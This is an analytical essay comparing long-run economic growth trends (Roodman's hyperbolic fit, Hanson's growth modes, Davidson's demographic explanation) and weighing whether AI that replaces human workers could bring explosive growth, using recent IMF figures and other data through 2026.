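Davidson's refits of Roodman's model give more support to accelerating growth than Garfinkel's regressions do. Both estimates of B from output before 1600 were positive, 0.18 with the oldest data and 0.50 without the first 5,000 years. These do not contradict Garfinkel, whose confidence interval contains the lower figure and reaches the higher one. But leaving out the oldest data raised Davidson's estimate, whereas in Garfinkel's weighted regression it made B fall towards zero. Davidson fitted Roodman's model to output, while Garfinkel fitted population growth directly. Because the effect of dropping the oldest data depends on which of these two reasonable methods is used, the estimates are not a good basis for a forecast.

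*Historical economic growth trends*, a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technological change, is more favorable to the smooth curve. It extrapolates from different periods of history to calculate when growth would become infinite. Data from the years 0 to 500 give a date between 1700 and 2000, data from 500 to 1000 give a date around 2100, and data from 1300 to 1950 give one in the late twentieth century. These dates are fairly close together for forecasts made up to 1,500 years ahead. But they rely on the same kind of population estimates, and changing the figure for 1 CE by half would move the earliest date a great deal.

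Some writers are much more confident than the data justify. Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, claims that population growth never stagnated, so the industrial revolution did not end a period of stagnation. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, has relied on the accelerating trend in his writing about AI, but in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* he calls the fit reasonable "(though ambiguous)" and says that he is far from confident.

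### Hanson's sequence of growth modes

Dropping the smooth curve doesn't remove the prospect of much faster growth. Hanson modelled world output since 2 million BCE as a series of exponential modes, each with its own constant doubling time. He combined an old mode x and a new mode y with the formula

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

where a sets how abrupt the change is. If a is 1, the two simply add up. If a is large, the economy switches sharply to whichever mode is larger. If a is close to zero, the new mode affects growth long before it is large. When y is a hundredth of the size of x, it already contributes 39% of the weight in the overall growth rate if a is 0.094, Hanson's estimate for industry. For farming, his estimate of a is 2.4, and the weight is practically zero.

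The table shows the May 2000 version of the model. Hanson included the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode for comparison, although it isn't a measure of output.

| Mode | Doubling time | Year it became dominant | Speed compared with the mode before | Increase in output beyond earlier modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | about 150 times | about 480-fold |
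| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | about 250 times | about 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 140 times | more than 580-fold |

Hanson assumed that the next mode would be faster than industry by one of the three ratios in the table. Dividing 6.3 years by each ratio gives doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow 67-million-fold in a year, so it would soon run into physical limits. Hanson also considered a much slower mode, with a doubling time of two years. That is still slightly faster than 30% a year, and he thought that growth at that rate would reach fundamental limits within a few decades.

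The timing is less clear. If industry lasts for as many doublings of output as farming or hunting did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. If it lasts for as many doublings as the growth of brains, the date is 2072. Counting only the growth of the dominant mode itself gives 2067, 2075 or 2120.

These forecasts depend heavily on the version of the model. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a June 1998 message, Hanson (1998) expected the next doubling time to be between one month and four years. By May 2000, his estimate was about two weeks. The abstract of the December version (Hanson 2000) says the pattern "weakly suggests" a growth mode with a doubling time of days, starting within the next century.

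Hanson's model fits the record with an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best simple hyperbola. But it has eight constants (a size and a growth rate for each of the three modes, and an exponent for each of the two transitions), so Christiano's point about extra parameters applies. The hunting mode is especially uncertain because Hanson had only two population estimates for the period before 10,000 BCE, and he drew on genetic studies for them. A commenter on Garfinkel's post noted that geneticists estimate an "effective" population size, which can shrink while the total number of people grows, for instance when one tribe wipes out another.

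To test the model, Hanson refitted it to data up to 1900. It predicted a 22-fold increase in output over the twentieth century, but the actual increase was 37-fold. The estimated doubling time for industry was nearly the same as with the full data, so he trusted the model more on speed than on timing. Later growth has not supported the speed either. On his figures, the farming and industrial modes should have had equal weight in 2020, which implies world growth of 5% to 6% a year, but growth in 2019 was 2.9%.

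Roodman objects to the sum of exponentials on theoretical grounds. It describes growth as a function of the date, so the beginnings of every later revolution must already have been present in 10,000 BCE, too small to notice. He knew of no simple theory in which the current state of the economy produces jumps. Hanson had suggested that a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, or that people in a larger economy make more attempts to find one, but he did not build either idea into his equations.

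The bigger problem is that the forecast rests on two transitions in world output, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry. The brain mode adds a third ratio only if we count the evolution of animals in the same reference class as economic growth. A commenter on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, also objected that "within a century or so" is hardly a prediction, because most readers will be dead before anyone can check it.

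Garfinkel drew a looser forecast from the same history. He thought that if growth has jumped twice, the odds of at least one more jump should be above 50%, though lower than Roodman's curve implies. He did not predict when it would happen.

The expected date of the next jump depends on whether jumps come at a steady rate per year or per doubling of output. Two jumps in 12,000 years would imply about a 1% chance of another in any 80-year period. But on Hanson's figures, output has doubled only about 26 times since 2 million BCE, and at 3% growth it will double more than three times between 2020 and 2100. Two jumps in 26 doublings would imply roughly a one in four chance of another by 2100. With only two jumps, either estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of several.

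## Does the reason growth stopped accelerating tell us which trend to use?

Counting past jumps gives only rough odds of another because it leaves out their causes. If we knew why growth sped up before about 1900 and then stopped speeding up, we could ask whether the same causes will be at work this century. If Davidson's explanation of both periods is right, the choice between the long-run hyperbolic fit and the modern trends depends mainly on whether AI will be able to replace human workers.

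### Why growth sped up and then settled

An input to production is accumulable if it increases when output increases. Machines are accumulable because people invest part of what they produce in more machines. Before about 1880, population was accumulable too, because most people lived near subsistence and extra food let more children survive. More people had more ideas, better ideas raised output, and higher output supported still more people. Because people can share ideas, doubling people, machines and technology together more than doubled output, which economists call increasing returns. When the inputs that produce increasing returns are all accumulable, growth tends to accelerate.

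After about 1880, because of the demographic transition, extra output in richer countries made people richer and better educated but no longer increased the population. Machines and technology could still accumulate, but on Davidson's account those two inputs alone don't have increasing returns, so growth stopped accelerating.

A small model can illustrate both periods. Suppose land is fixed, output equals technology times the square root of population, and each person adds the same amount to technology every year. While people live at subsistence, population rises until income per person returns to its original level, so doubling technology quadruples the population. Four times as many people add four times as much to technology each year, but technology is only twice as advanced, so its growth rate doubles.

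The growth rate in this model therefore doubles each time output quadruples. That corresponds to a B of 0.5, close to Roodman's 0.55. If output initially grows by 0.1% a year, the growth rate takes 1,000 years to reach 0.2%, 500 more to reach 0.4%, 250 more to reach 0.8% and 125 more to reach 1.6%. The table shows output growth from then on in three cases.

| Years later | Population still follows output | Population grows 1.6% a year regardless | Population stops growing |
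|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 50 | 2.7% | 1.9% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 8.0% | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| Long run | Infinite after 125 years | 2.4% | 0% |

With population growth fixed at 1.6%, output growth still rises for a while before levelling off, because technology has yet to catch up with the larger population. Income per person, which had been constant, eventually grows by 0.8% a year.

The column in which population follows output can't be right for long. It gives 30% growth after about 118 years, but only if population also grows by 30% a year. Davidson describes a 2001 model by Charles Jones in which raising each child takes a fixed amount of time, which limits population growth even without a demographic transition. If that is right, the hyperbolic curve could never have reached 30% through births alone. Reaching it would require another kind of worker that people can produce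 much faster than children.

Jones's model also has a demographic transition. As incomes rise from subsistence, fewer people die and parents have time for more children, but at higher wages people choose to work more and have fewer. Growth then settles at a rate that depends on the minimum birth and death rates Jones assumed. Davidson also describes a model by Oded Galor and David Weil in which faster technological progress makes education more valuable, so parents have fewer children and educate them better. Having fewer people then slows progress, which pushes growth back to a stable rate.

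These models give the same reason for the end of acceleration but different predictions for what follows. In Jones's model, growth in income per person still depends on population growth, so it should slow as population growth slows. In Galor and Weil's, income per person keeps growing at a constant rate even after population stops growing. The demographic explanation alone therefore doesn't determine whether we should extend the two percent frontier trend or expect a slowdown.

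### Testing the link from people to ideas

The link between population and ideas is hard to test by comparing modern countries, because countries copy each other's inventions. Belgium's growth comes mostly from ideas that people elsewhere had, so its population is a poor predictor of how fast it should grow. A fair test would compare economies that can't share ideas.

Kremer found a natural experiment of this kind in five regions that had been isolated from one another since about 10,000 BCE: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. All five began with hunter-gatherers. According to Davidson, their levels of technology in 1500 ranked in the same order as their populations about 10,000 years earlier.

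If the ranking had nothing to do with population, the chance of a perfect match among five regions would be 1 in 120. That is fairly strong evidence of some connection, but population may not be the cause. The regions with more people were also much larger, with more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate and more varied environments to learn from. Davidson suggests further research on whether something else explains the ranking better.

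Kremer's comparison also tests only part of the explanation. If a larger population has more ideas, larger regions should be more advanced by 1500 even if growth never accelerated within any of them. The evidence that incomes stayed near subsistence until about 1800 supports the link from output to population, but the population figures are too poor to show whether the whole loop made growth speed up steadily.

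### Other reasons why acceleration might have ended

Ideas might have become much harder to find around 1900. In that case, growth could have stopped accelerating even if population had kept rising with output, and AI workers might not make it accelerate again.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, give a condition for growth to accelerate. They use an estimate from the study by Bloom and colleagues that doubling the resources for research eventually multiplies technology by 2^0.32, an increase of about 25%. Doubling the other accumulable inputs multiplies output by 2^β, where β is their combined exponent in the production function. If β + 0.32 is greater than 1, doubling both research resources and the other inputs more than doubles output, and growth accelerates.

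The table applies the condition to three situations. The exponent of 0.3 for machines is in line with Erdil and Besiroglu's assumptions, but the 0.2 for land before the transition is only an illustration.

| Situation | Accumulable inputs besides technology | β | β + 0.32 | Does growth accelerate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the transition | Machines and people | 0.8 | 1.12 | Yes |
| Since the transition | Machines | 0.3 | 0.62 | No |
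| AI can replace all workers | Machines and AI workers | 1 | 1.32 | Yes |

If population grows with output, the condition fails only when the exponent on land and other fixed resources is above 0.32, which is plausible for a farming economy but unlikely for a modern one. The calculation supports Davidson's view that growth would have kept accelerating in the twentieth century if population had still risen with output, even though research was getting harder. He also finds that the demographic transition would have ended the acceleration even if research had become harder much more slowly. He concludes that the transition was probably the crucial factor, though he thinks it reasonable to be unsure.

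The 0.32 comes from twentieth-century data for the United States, and nobody can measure it for the Middle Ages. If it was the same then, and land had an exponent of 0.5 as in the small model, growth would not have accelerated before 1880. So this evidence supports the claim that harder research didn't stop the acceleration more strongly than the claim that growth had been accelerating for a long time.

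The dates fit the demographic explanation reasonably well. Birth rates fell first in rich countries, and growth rates in the richest economies stopped rising around 1900. World growth kept rising until about 1960, and world population growth peaked during the 1960s. But this is a single episode, and much else changed in the same decades, including schooling, the spread of formal research and the movement of workers out of farming.

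Explanations based on institutions or on a one-off transformation are harder to rule out. Erdil and Besiroglu give some weight to the view that institutions such as laws and property rights are more fundamental to growth than the number of people. On that view, adding AI workers might not be enough to produce explosive growth. Jones's 2001 model matches the sudden rise in living standards around the industrial revolution better when he adds a change of this kind, in the form of shocks that increase the share of income going to inventors. Davidson acknowledges that most papers on very long-run growth emphasise a structural change at about that time, but he still thinks increasing returns played an important part alongside such changes.

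### What AI would have to do

If AI systems could do everything workers do, people could increase the supply of labour by investing output in more AI systems. The loop that existed before 1880 would then return, with AI systems rather than children adding to the workforce. Davidson says we should not trust the long-run hyperbolic models unless AI of this kind exists.

He makes the same argument by treating AI as capital. Today, buying more laptops eventually adds nothing, because nobody is left to use them. If AI could replace the users as well as the laptops, investment would no longer hit this limit.

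The economist Anton Korinek reviewed a draft of Davidson's report in *Comments on GWP Growth* and recommended a more general condition. It requires increasing returns to all the accumulable inputs together, whichever inputs they are, since capital might largely take over the role of labour. Davidson revised the report to use this wording.

The case for explosive growth after full automation doesn't depend entirely on the ancient record. Erdil and Besiroglu also consider a model in which technology never improves. AI workers and machines both increase through investment, and doubling both doubles output. In this model, growth exceeds 30% a year if building an AI system that can do one person's work costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output invested. If that share is 20%, the limit is about $15,000. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate a cost of about $15,000 per AI worker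 from the price of computing hardware and an estimate of how much computation the human brain does.

So explosive growth is only just possible under those assumptions, and the estimate of the brain's computation is very uncertain. If a system needed ten times as much computation, the cost would be far above the limit unless hardware became cheaper. The calculation is still useful because it comes from a standard model of modern growth, so someone who doubts that growth accelerated before 1700 could accept it.

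Automating research alone may not be enough to make growth accelerate. Davidson discusses a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in which machines do all the research but people still produce all the goods. In this model, growth slows over time if each new idea makes the next one harder to find (a negative φ in the research equation). Davidson's main reply is that automated researchers would probably work out how to automate the production of goods too.

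*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion (2026)* adds that the number of automated researchers has to keep increasing to sustain exponential growth when ideas are getting harder to find. Better algorithms let the same computers run more of them, which has the same effect as population growth. But if AI systems become more capable without needing less compute to run, their number stays fixed, and the demographic problem could return in an automated economy.

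### How much a few human tasks could hold back

Benjamin Jones expects the things that improve slowly to hold back growth from AI too. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but adding more cars wouldn't get anyone across town faster. Similarly, an AI system that needed a larger particle collider to choose between its theories would have to wait for people to build one.

In the model by Aghion, Jones and Jones, output consists of many essential tasks, so growth depends on "what is essential but hard to improve". If even one task cannot be automated, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve at that task.

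In their exchange, Jones and Davidson put numbers on how tight this limit would be. Jones calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson got a fourfold increase. Their answers depend on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If AI becomes infinitely productive at some tasks and the rest don't change, output increases by a factor of

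(1 ÷ share of tasks left)^(e ÷ (1 − e))

where e is the elasticity, which here is less than 1. Davidson used an elasticity of 2/3, and in this formula Jones's answer corresponds to about 0.37. The difference becomes enormous as AI takes over more tasks:

| Share of tasks AI takes over | Output with e = 0.37 | Output with e = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 3.8 times | 100 times |
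| 99% | 15 times | 10,000 times |

Ten years of growth at 30% would increase output about 14-fold. For that to happen, AI would need to take over about 73% of tasks with Davidson's elasticity, and about 99% with the lower one. The formula overstates the gain by assuming AI is infinitely productive at the tasks it takes over, but it also leaves out the gain from moving displaced workers into the remaining tasks.

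Several recent papers claim that growth can't explode while any bottleneck remains. *Some Simple Economics of AGI (2026)* argues that checking AI's work is the last such bottleneck, and that even if AI does 99% of the work, the 1% of essential human oversight prevents a singularity. The table supports this if a singularity means growth without limit, since output is finite in every row. But even with the lower elasticity, a 15-fold rise is enough for about ten years of growth at 30%, so explosive growth as Davidson defines it requires much less automation than unlimited growth does.

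Growth could also keep accelerating even if some tasks remain unautomated at every date. If AI takes over half of the remaining tasks in one year, two thirds of what is left in the next and three quarters in the year after, the automated share rises from 0% to 50%, then 83%, then 96%. Davidson doesn't predict this pattern but finds it about as plausible as automating a constant share of the remaining tasks each year. *Bridging Distant Ideas (2026)* describes a recent model in which a singularity is similarly possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's finding that growth explodes only if automation removes every weak link doesn't really contradict this, because in Davidson's example AI eventually takes over every task.

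How long a bottleneck lasts depends on the task. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model (2025)* assumes that some essential tasks are physical, such as those that need dexterity. If computing power is limited, people may keep these tasks because automating them would take too much of it. If computing power grows without limit, people keep such tasks permanently only if no amount of computing can automate at least one of them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement (2026)* lists possible bottlenecks in AI research. AI systems may lack the judgment to choose good research projects, and laboratories may run short of data or of computing power for experiments and training.

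People might also prefer humans for some jobs, such as caring for the sick. Davidson thinks this is unlikely to prevent explosive growth on its own, since a group without that preference could grow much faster than everyone else. Erdil and Besiroglu find that many objections of this kind lack numbers and conclude that none of the nine they examine is decisive. They consider regulation a serious obstacle, but think it would need lasting cooperation between countries.

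Benjamin Jones gives more weight to politics. Most people live in countries that don't make full use of existing technology, often because of how those countries are governed, and doctors, lawyers and public employees displaced by AI would resist it. Davidson replied that if one region allowed automation, it would grow so quickly that others would copy it or its economy would come to make up most of world output. His reply concerns world output over several decades, and resistance could still delay explosive growth beyond 2100.

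Davidson also suggested a route to rapid growth that doesn't require new technology at the frontier. Some people already consume more than $1 million a year, so raising everyone to that level would increase average income about 100-fold. That would take about 18 years at 30% growth. Jones answered that this is catch-up growth, which would require AI to solve problems such as corruption and insecure property rights. If it happened, world output would grow explosively with little change in the 2% growth trend at the frontier.

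### Choosing a trend by forecasting AI

If Davidson's explanation is right, the economic record can't provide much of an independent check on Cotra's forecast about AI. The hyperbolic trend applies if AI replaces workers, and a steady or slowing trend applies if it doesn't, so a forecaster has to predict whether AI will replace workers before choosing a trend.

Roodman's date of 2043 for 30% growth also means little, because his model treats labour as accumulable even for the years when it wasn't. Davidson recommends delaying such dates by however long it takes to develop AI that can speed up growth. If that takes 30 years, the median date from his growth multiplier model moves from 2093 to about 2123.

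Korinek agrees that the growth record can't predict when this kind of AI will arrive. It could only if technology had been gradually getting better at replacing labour over the past two centuries, and he sees no clear sign of that in the data. Davidson reports a similar result from William Nordhaus, who looked for early signs of explosive growth in US data up to 2014. Five of his seven tests found none, and the other two suggested a trend so slow that explosive growth would begin in about 2100. Davidson lowered his probability of explosive growth before 2040 but not in the second half of the century, because he doesn't know how much warning such data would give.

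Korinek is also wary of treating any growth trend as a law. Living things stayed single-celled for billions of years, then grew larger, eventually reaching the size of dinosaurs. Someone who extrapolated that acceleration might have expected animals tall enough to reach the Moon. The analogy is a good warning against extending a curve without knowing what produced it. It is weaker against Davidson's argument, because Davidson identifies a cause and predicts when it should stop and start again. But Korinek prefers to explain the change in growth around the industrial revolution as a structural break, and he suspects that several unrelated processes may have produced what looks like one trend. He would give some weight to extending exponential growth, some to extending super-exponential growth and a significant amount to neither.

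Benjamin Jones disputes what the past acceleration shows about the size of a future one. A rise from 0.3% to 3% is tenfold, but if earlier growth was 0.03%, the rise was 100-fold, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite. He argues that the reliable lesson from history is that growth can rise by about three percentage points. Davidson accepted that the ratio is sensitive and said he would rely on it less. He still thought it was a useful reply to anyone who dismisses 30% growth out of hand, since an economist in 1600 who reasoned like Jones would have ruled out 3%. But both arguments start from the size of past increases. If growth rises again because AI replaces workers, the size of the increase depends on how quickly people can build AI systems and on which tasks remain, and we can learn little about either from past growth rates.

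In Restrepo's model, for example, which several of the recent papers build on, long-run growth comes from the expansion of computing power once AI can do every task that growth depends on. A forecaster who accepted that model would extrapolate the supply of computing power instead of any of the three historical trends.

Even then, the result might not appear in gross world product, which counts goods and services that people consume or invest in. Korinek imagines two trading islands, one of people and one of AI systems. The AI island's production nearly doubles every year, but the services it sells are only a small part of what people buy, and its demand for energy raises the prices people pay. Output as people measure it would then grow only modestly, and he considers this one of the central scenarios. If he is right, AI could replace human workers without gross world product ever growing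 by 30% a year.

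## Has growth since these forecasts were made favoured any of the trends?

Davidson and Roodman used data up to 2019, so growth since then is a small test of each trend. The growth figures in the table come from the April tables in the International Monetary Fund (IMF)'s *Statistical Appendix* (2026), except the world figure for 2025, which is the revised one in The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). All figures are percentages, and those for 2026 are forecasts.

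| Year | World output | US output per person |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | −2.7 | −2.9 |
| 2021 | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| 2022 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| 2023 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| 2024 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| 2025 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 2026 | 3.1 | 2.0 |

The 2025 figure for the United States will probably rise a little. In April the IMF put total US growth that year at 2.1%, but its October edition put it at 2.3%, according to Gulf News' *World economy near its breaking point, IMF cautions* (2026).

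Compounding these rates gives the total growth from 2019 to 2026, which the next table compares with what each trend implied. Both hyperbolic rows use Roodman's B of 0.55 and leave out random shocks.

| Trend | Total growth, 2019–2026 | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman's equation, starting from its own 7% | 77% | 8.5% |
| Same B, starting from 3% | 25% | 3.2% |
| Post-1900 trend of 3% | 23% | 3.0% |
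| **Actual world output** | **23%** | **3.0%** |
| Two percent frontier trend | 15% | 2.0% |
| **Actual US output per person** | **13%** | **1.7%** |

Despite the pandemic, world output grew at almost exactly its post-1900 average rate. The IMF weights countries by the purchasing power of their incomes, which gives more weight to fast-growing poorer countries. At market exchange rates, average growth is about 2.6%. Freight News' *Global economy to grow 2.6% in 2026* reports forecasts that would make the 2020s the weakest decade for world growth since the 1960s.

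US growth fell slightly short of 2%. A single recession can cause a gap of that size, so the shortfall doesn't show whether the frontier trend is fading, as Philippon's additive model implies it is.

Roodman's equation did badly as a point forecast. If we restart it from 2026 output without re-estimating anything, it gives current growth of about 7.8% and reaches 30% growth in 2043 instead of 2039, so the date has moved four years later in seven years.

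### How far seven years should change the weights

A forecaster who gave some weight to each trend can update those weights with Bayes' rule. She multiplies each weight by the probability of the actual outcome under that trend, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 100%.

Suppose she considers only the first three rows of the table and treats average growth over the seven years as normally distributed under each. For the two slower trends, she uses the averages in the table and a standard deviation of one percentage point. For Roodman's model, she uses a mean of 8% and a standard deviation of five points, which is roughly what his fitted shocks imply over seven years. Her starting weights are only illustrative.

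| Trend | Weight before | Probability density at 3.0% growth | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman's model | 20% | 0.05 | 3% |
| Same B, starting from 3% | 20% | 0.39 | 24% |
| Steady 3% growth | 60% | 0.40 | 73% |

The growth observed since the forecast is about eight times as probable under steady growth as under Roodman's model. The ratio is no larger because his model allows for big shocks, and average growth of 3% is only one standard deviation below its mean. With a standard deviation of two points instead of five, the ratio would have been about 45. A forecaster who trusted the model's smooth curve should therefore largely abandon the dates it predicts, and one who took the shocks seriously should put substantially less weight on the model.

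The second row hardly loses any weight. A hyperbolic curve that starts from 3% growth reaches only 3.4% by 2026, 4% in about 2034, 5% in about 2043 and 30% in about 2074. Recessions and recoveries easily hide a difference of 0.4 percentage points. Growth near 3% in the 2020s therefore fits the curve, but it would be strong evidence against the curve if it continued into the 2040s.

Recent growth is also only weak evidence against a sudden jump. Someone who put the chance of a jump at 1% a year would have expected seven years without one with 93% probability, so those years should barely change her view. On Davidson's account, growth accelerates again only once AI can replace human workers, so slow growth before then isn't evidence against him. That makes his view hard to test for now. If AI did replace workers and growth stayed near 3% for decades, that would be strong evidence against it.

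### The doomsday forecast of 1960

An earlier hyperbolic forecast can be tested over a much longer period. In 1960, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a curve to world population since the birth of Jesus and extended it until it reached infinity, in 2026. Roodman, who describes the forecast in his Open Philanthropy article, thinks they were joking, since they set the date as Friday 13 November.

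On the simplest hyperbola, with B = 1, the growth rate in any year is 1 divided by the number of years left until the curve ends. A curve that ends in November 2026 therefore implies growth of 1.5% in 1960 and 1.7% in 1968. Population actually grew by 2.1% in 1968, so eight years after the forecast it was growing faster than the curve implied.

Population growth peaked that year and has since fallen by half. The curve projected growth of 3.7% a year by 2000 and about 15% by 2020. It also projected that the population in 2020 would be nearly ten times that of 1960, but it was only about 2.6 times as large.

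The forecast failed because of the demographic transition, which no one could have predicted from the earlier population figures. Extending from 1968 the latest growth rate, 2.1% a year, would also have failed, though less badly, overestimating the 2026 population by about 40%.

The failure of von Foerster's population curve is relevant to Roodman's output curve because output grew mostly through population until 1800, so both curves extend much the same early history. Roodman accepts that the failure should make forecasters humble, but doesn't think it settles the matter for output. He notes that output growth has slowed less than population growth, partly because countries such as China have been catching up, and that past slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation such as the European Enlightenment. The second point is a fairly weak reply, because von Foerster's curve failed for a known reason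 that still applies.

### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching acceleration

Growth rates may be a poor early warning of explosive growth, since they stay low for most of a hyperbolic curve. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) asked whether rapid progress in computing could spread to the whole economy. By "singularity" he meant growth that rises without limit. His tests use signs that should appear before growth rates rise much, and the results led Davidson to lower his probability of explosive growth before 2040.

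The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. Whether that speeds up overall growth depends on the elasticity of substitution between information and everything else. If it is above 1, people and firms shift their spending towards information as it gets cheaper, and growth rises. If it is below 1, the things that improve slowly hold growth back, as Benjamin Jones argued. Nordhaus found that easy substitution by consumers can raise growth only to the rate of the fastest-improving sector, while easy substitution in production can make growth rise without limit.

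One of his simulations, described in the Overcoming Bias post *Failed Singularity Model*, assumes a constant workforce, an elasticity of 1.25 and technology that makes capital 10% more productive every year. Growth accelerates even though the pace of innovation never changes.

A simplified version shows why. Let θ be the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, and suppose the capital stock grows as fast as output, at a rate g. Effective capital then grows at 10% + g, and output grows at θ times that:

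g = θ × (10% + g), so g = 10% × θ ÷ (1 − θ)

With an elasticity of 1.25, θ itself rises by 2% a year, which is 10% × (1 − 1/1.25). Starting from a share of 30%, the model gives:

| Years | Capital's share of income | Growth of output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 4.3% |
| 20 | 45% | 8.1% |
| 40 | 67% | 20% |
| 46 | 75% | 30% |

Capital's share rises a long way before growth gets near 30%, so it could give decades of warning. In the same model with an elasticity of 0.8, capital's share instead falls to 18% after 20 years, and growth drops to 2.2%.

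Nordhaus tested this reasoning for consumers using US data on spending and prices for 89 kinds of goods and services from 1929 to 2012. If information and other goods were easy to substitute, spending should have grown fastest where prices fell most. It generally grew more slowly there, which suggests an elasticity of substitution below 1. On the production side, according to Futurism, he looked for signs such as faster productivity growth, a rising capital share and a faster fall in the price of capital goods.

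An early draft tested six predictions and rejected four. In the later version, five tests failed, including productivity growth, and only the two slow trends pointing to about 2100 remained.

Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* was published in a journal in 2021, but its data end in 2014, before modern AI systems, so its tests can't show whether AI has since raised the elasticity. A machine that takes over a worker's whole job substitutes for labour much more easily than a faster calculator does. If AI makes such machines common, the warning signs could appear and grow much faster than the old data suggest.

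### Whether early signs would appear in one sector first

An acceleration caused by AI would probably show up first in the industries that supply or use AI most heavily, since these are a small part of world output. The clearest signs in 2026 are in investment. Business Standard's *AI investment props up global growth, but war, debt threaten outlook* (2026) reports that the IMF's forecasts are slightly better mainly because of strong spending on AI infrastructure, which has offset high oil prices caused by war in the Middle East. The IMF's economists also warned that growth is becoming concentrated in fewer countries, with 32 accounting for 95% of world growth in October, compared with 54 in April.

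Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, grew by 8.7% in 2025. The IMF's April forecast was for growth to fall to 5.2% in 2026, 3.0% in 2027 and 2.1% by 2031, so the IMF was treating the surge as temporary.

A country can grow fast for reasons that don't spread to others. After Guyana began pumping oil, its output grew more than fivefold between 2019 and 2024, an average of about 40% a year. That is well above the threshold for explosive growth, but it had no noticeable effect on world output. Taiwan's growth has more to do with AI than Guyana's, but it also depends on foreign buyers continuing to order chips.

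The AI boom is hard to see in total US output and investment. Many of the chips and other parts come from abroad, and imports don't count towards a country's output, so the IMF expects them to offset the boost from AI. In April it forecast that total US fixed investment, which includes housing and roads as well as data centres, would rise 3.8% in 2026, the same as in 2023 and less than the 5.0% of 2018.

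Investment is also an ambiguous sign because it reflects what firms expect AI to earn. Building a data centre raises output in the year of construction even if nobody ever uses it. In one scenario in IANS's *IMF sees US growth at 2.3 pc through 2027* (2026), returns from AI disappoint, US share prices fall by 20%, and by 2028 US output is 1.8% below the IMF's main forecast. Nordhaus's reasoning suggests that a better sign is whether customers spend a growing share of their income on AI as it gets cheaper.

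Productivity would be more direct evidence, but the figures can be read in two ways. The IMF's output and employment tables imply growth in US output per worker of about 1.8% a year from 2020 to 2026, compared with about 1.1% a year from 2008 to 2017. Growth in output per person also rose, from 0.8% a year in the earlier decade to a projected 1.9% for 2018 to 2027. In manufacturing, hourly productivity grew by 2.3% in 2025, after averaging 0.5% a year from 2008 to 2017. An optimist could see this as the start of a break in the trend.

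But the earlier decade began with the financial crisis, which makes later growth look strong by comparison, and 1.9% is just the old frontier trend. The improvement also began before 2023, when few firms used the new AI systems. Manufacturing productivity grew by 1.8% in 2021 and fell by 2.1% in 2022, so one good year in manufacturing is weak evidence of a faster trend.

Yearly growth in output per worker is just as erratic, at 2.6% in 2024, 0.7% in 2025 and a forecast 2.2% in 2026. Over the seven years its standard deviation is about 1.8 points. If the years were independent, the seven-year average would have a standard error of about 0.7 points, which is as large as the whole improvement since 2008–2017. AI may have contributed to US productivity by 2026, but we can't separate its contribution from ordinary variation using these figures.

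## How have forecasters justified choosing or blending the trends?

Growth since 2019 has not settled which trend to use, so forecasters have to argue for their choice. Davidson first put some weight on both the steady growth of frontier output per person and the long acceleration of world output, then considered reasons to change those weights. He based his final estimate on a forecast about AI rather than on weighted trends.

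### Weighting by how far ahead the forecast looks

Davidson would rely mostly on the modern trend for near-term predictions and give increasing weight to the long-run trend for later dates, because it draws on a longer series. He doesn't give a formula. His growth multiplier model gives a 10% chance of explosive growth by 2036, 50% by 2093 and 70% by 2200. Suppose a forecaster gives that model a weight of 10% for 2036, 30% for 2093 and 50% for 2200, and thinks explosive growth has practically no chance under the modern trend. Her probabilities are then 1%, 15% and 35%.

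The rule is intuitive because the last decade is a good guide to next year's growth but a small sample of what can happen in a century. However, a long series helps forecast a distant date only if the process that produced it still operates, and by Davidson's own account the process behind the long acceleration stopped in about 1880. The modern trend also isn't especially short, at about 150 years.

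The rule also has a logical problem if a weight is the probability that a model is correct, because that probability shouldn't depend on the date being forecast. The rule makes more sense if the weight on alternatives to the modern trend is the probability that the modern trend will have ended by that date. If the trend has a 0.5% chance of ending each year, the chance that it ends is 5% within 10 years and 33% within 80. The weight on alternatives therefore rises for later dates, as Davidson recommends. But the forecaster now has to estimate how often steady trends end, and growth could slow after the trend ends instead of speeding up.

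### Ignorance as an argument

Davidson calls his starting attitude the "ignorance story". Growth has risen a great deal in the past, and nobody fully understands why, so he thinks 120 years of steady growth is too little evidence to rule out another rise.

The main advantage of this argument is that it doesn't need reliable figures for ancient output. Even Garfinkel accepts that growth rose around the industrial revolution. The argument therefore counts against the near-zero probabilities that the statistical models produce.

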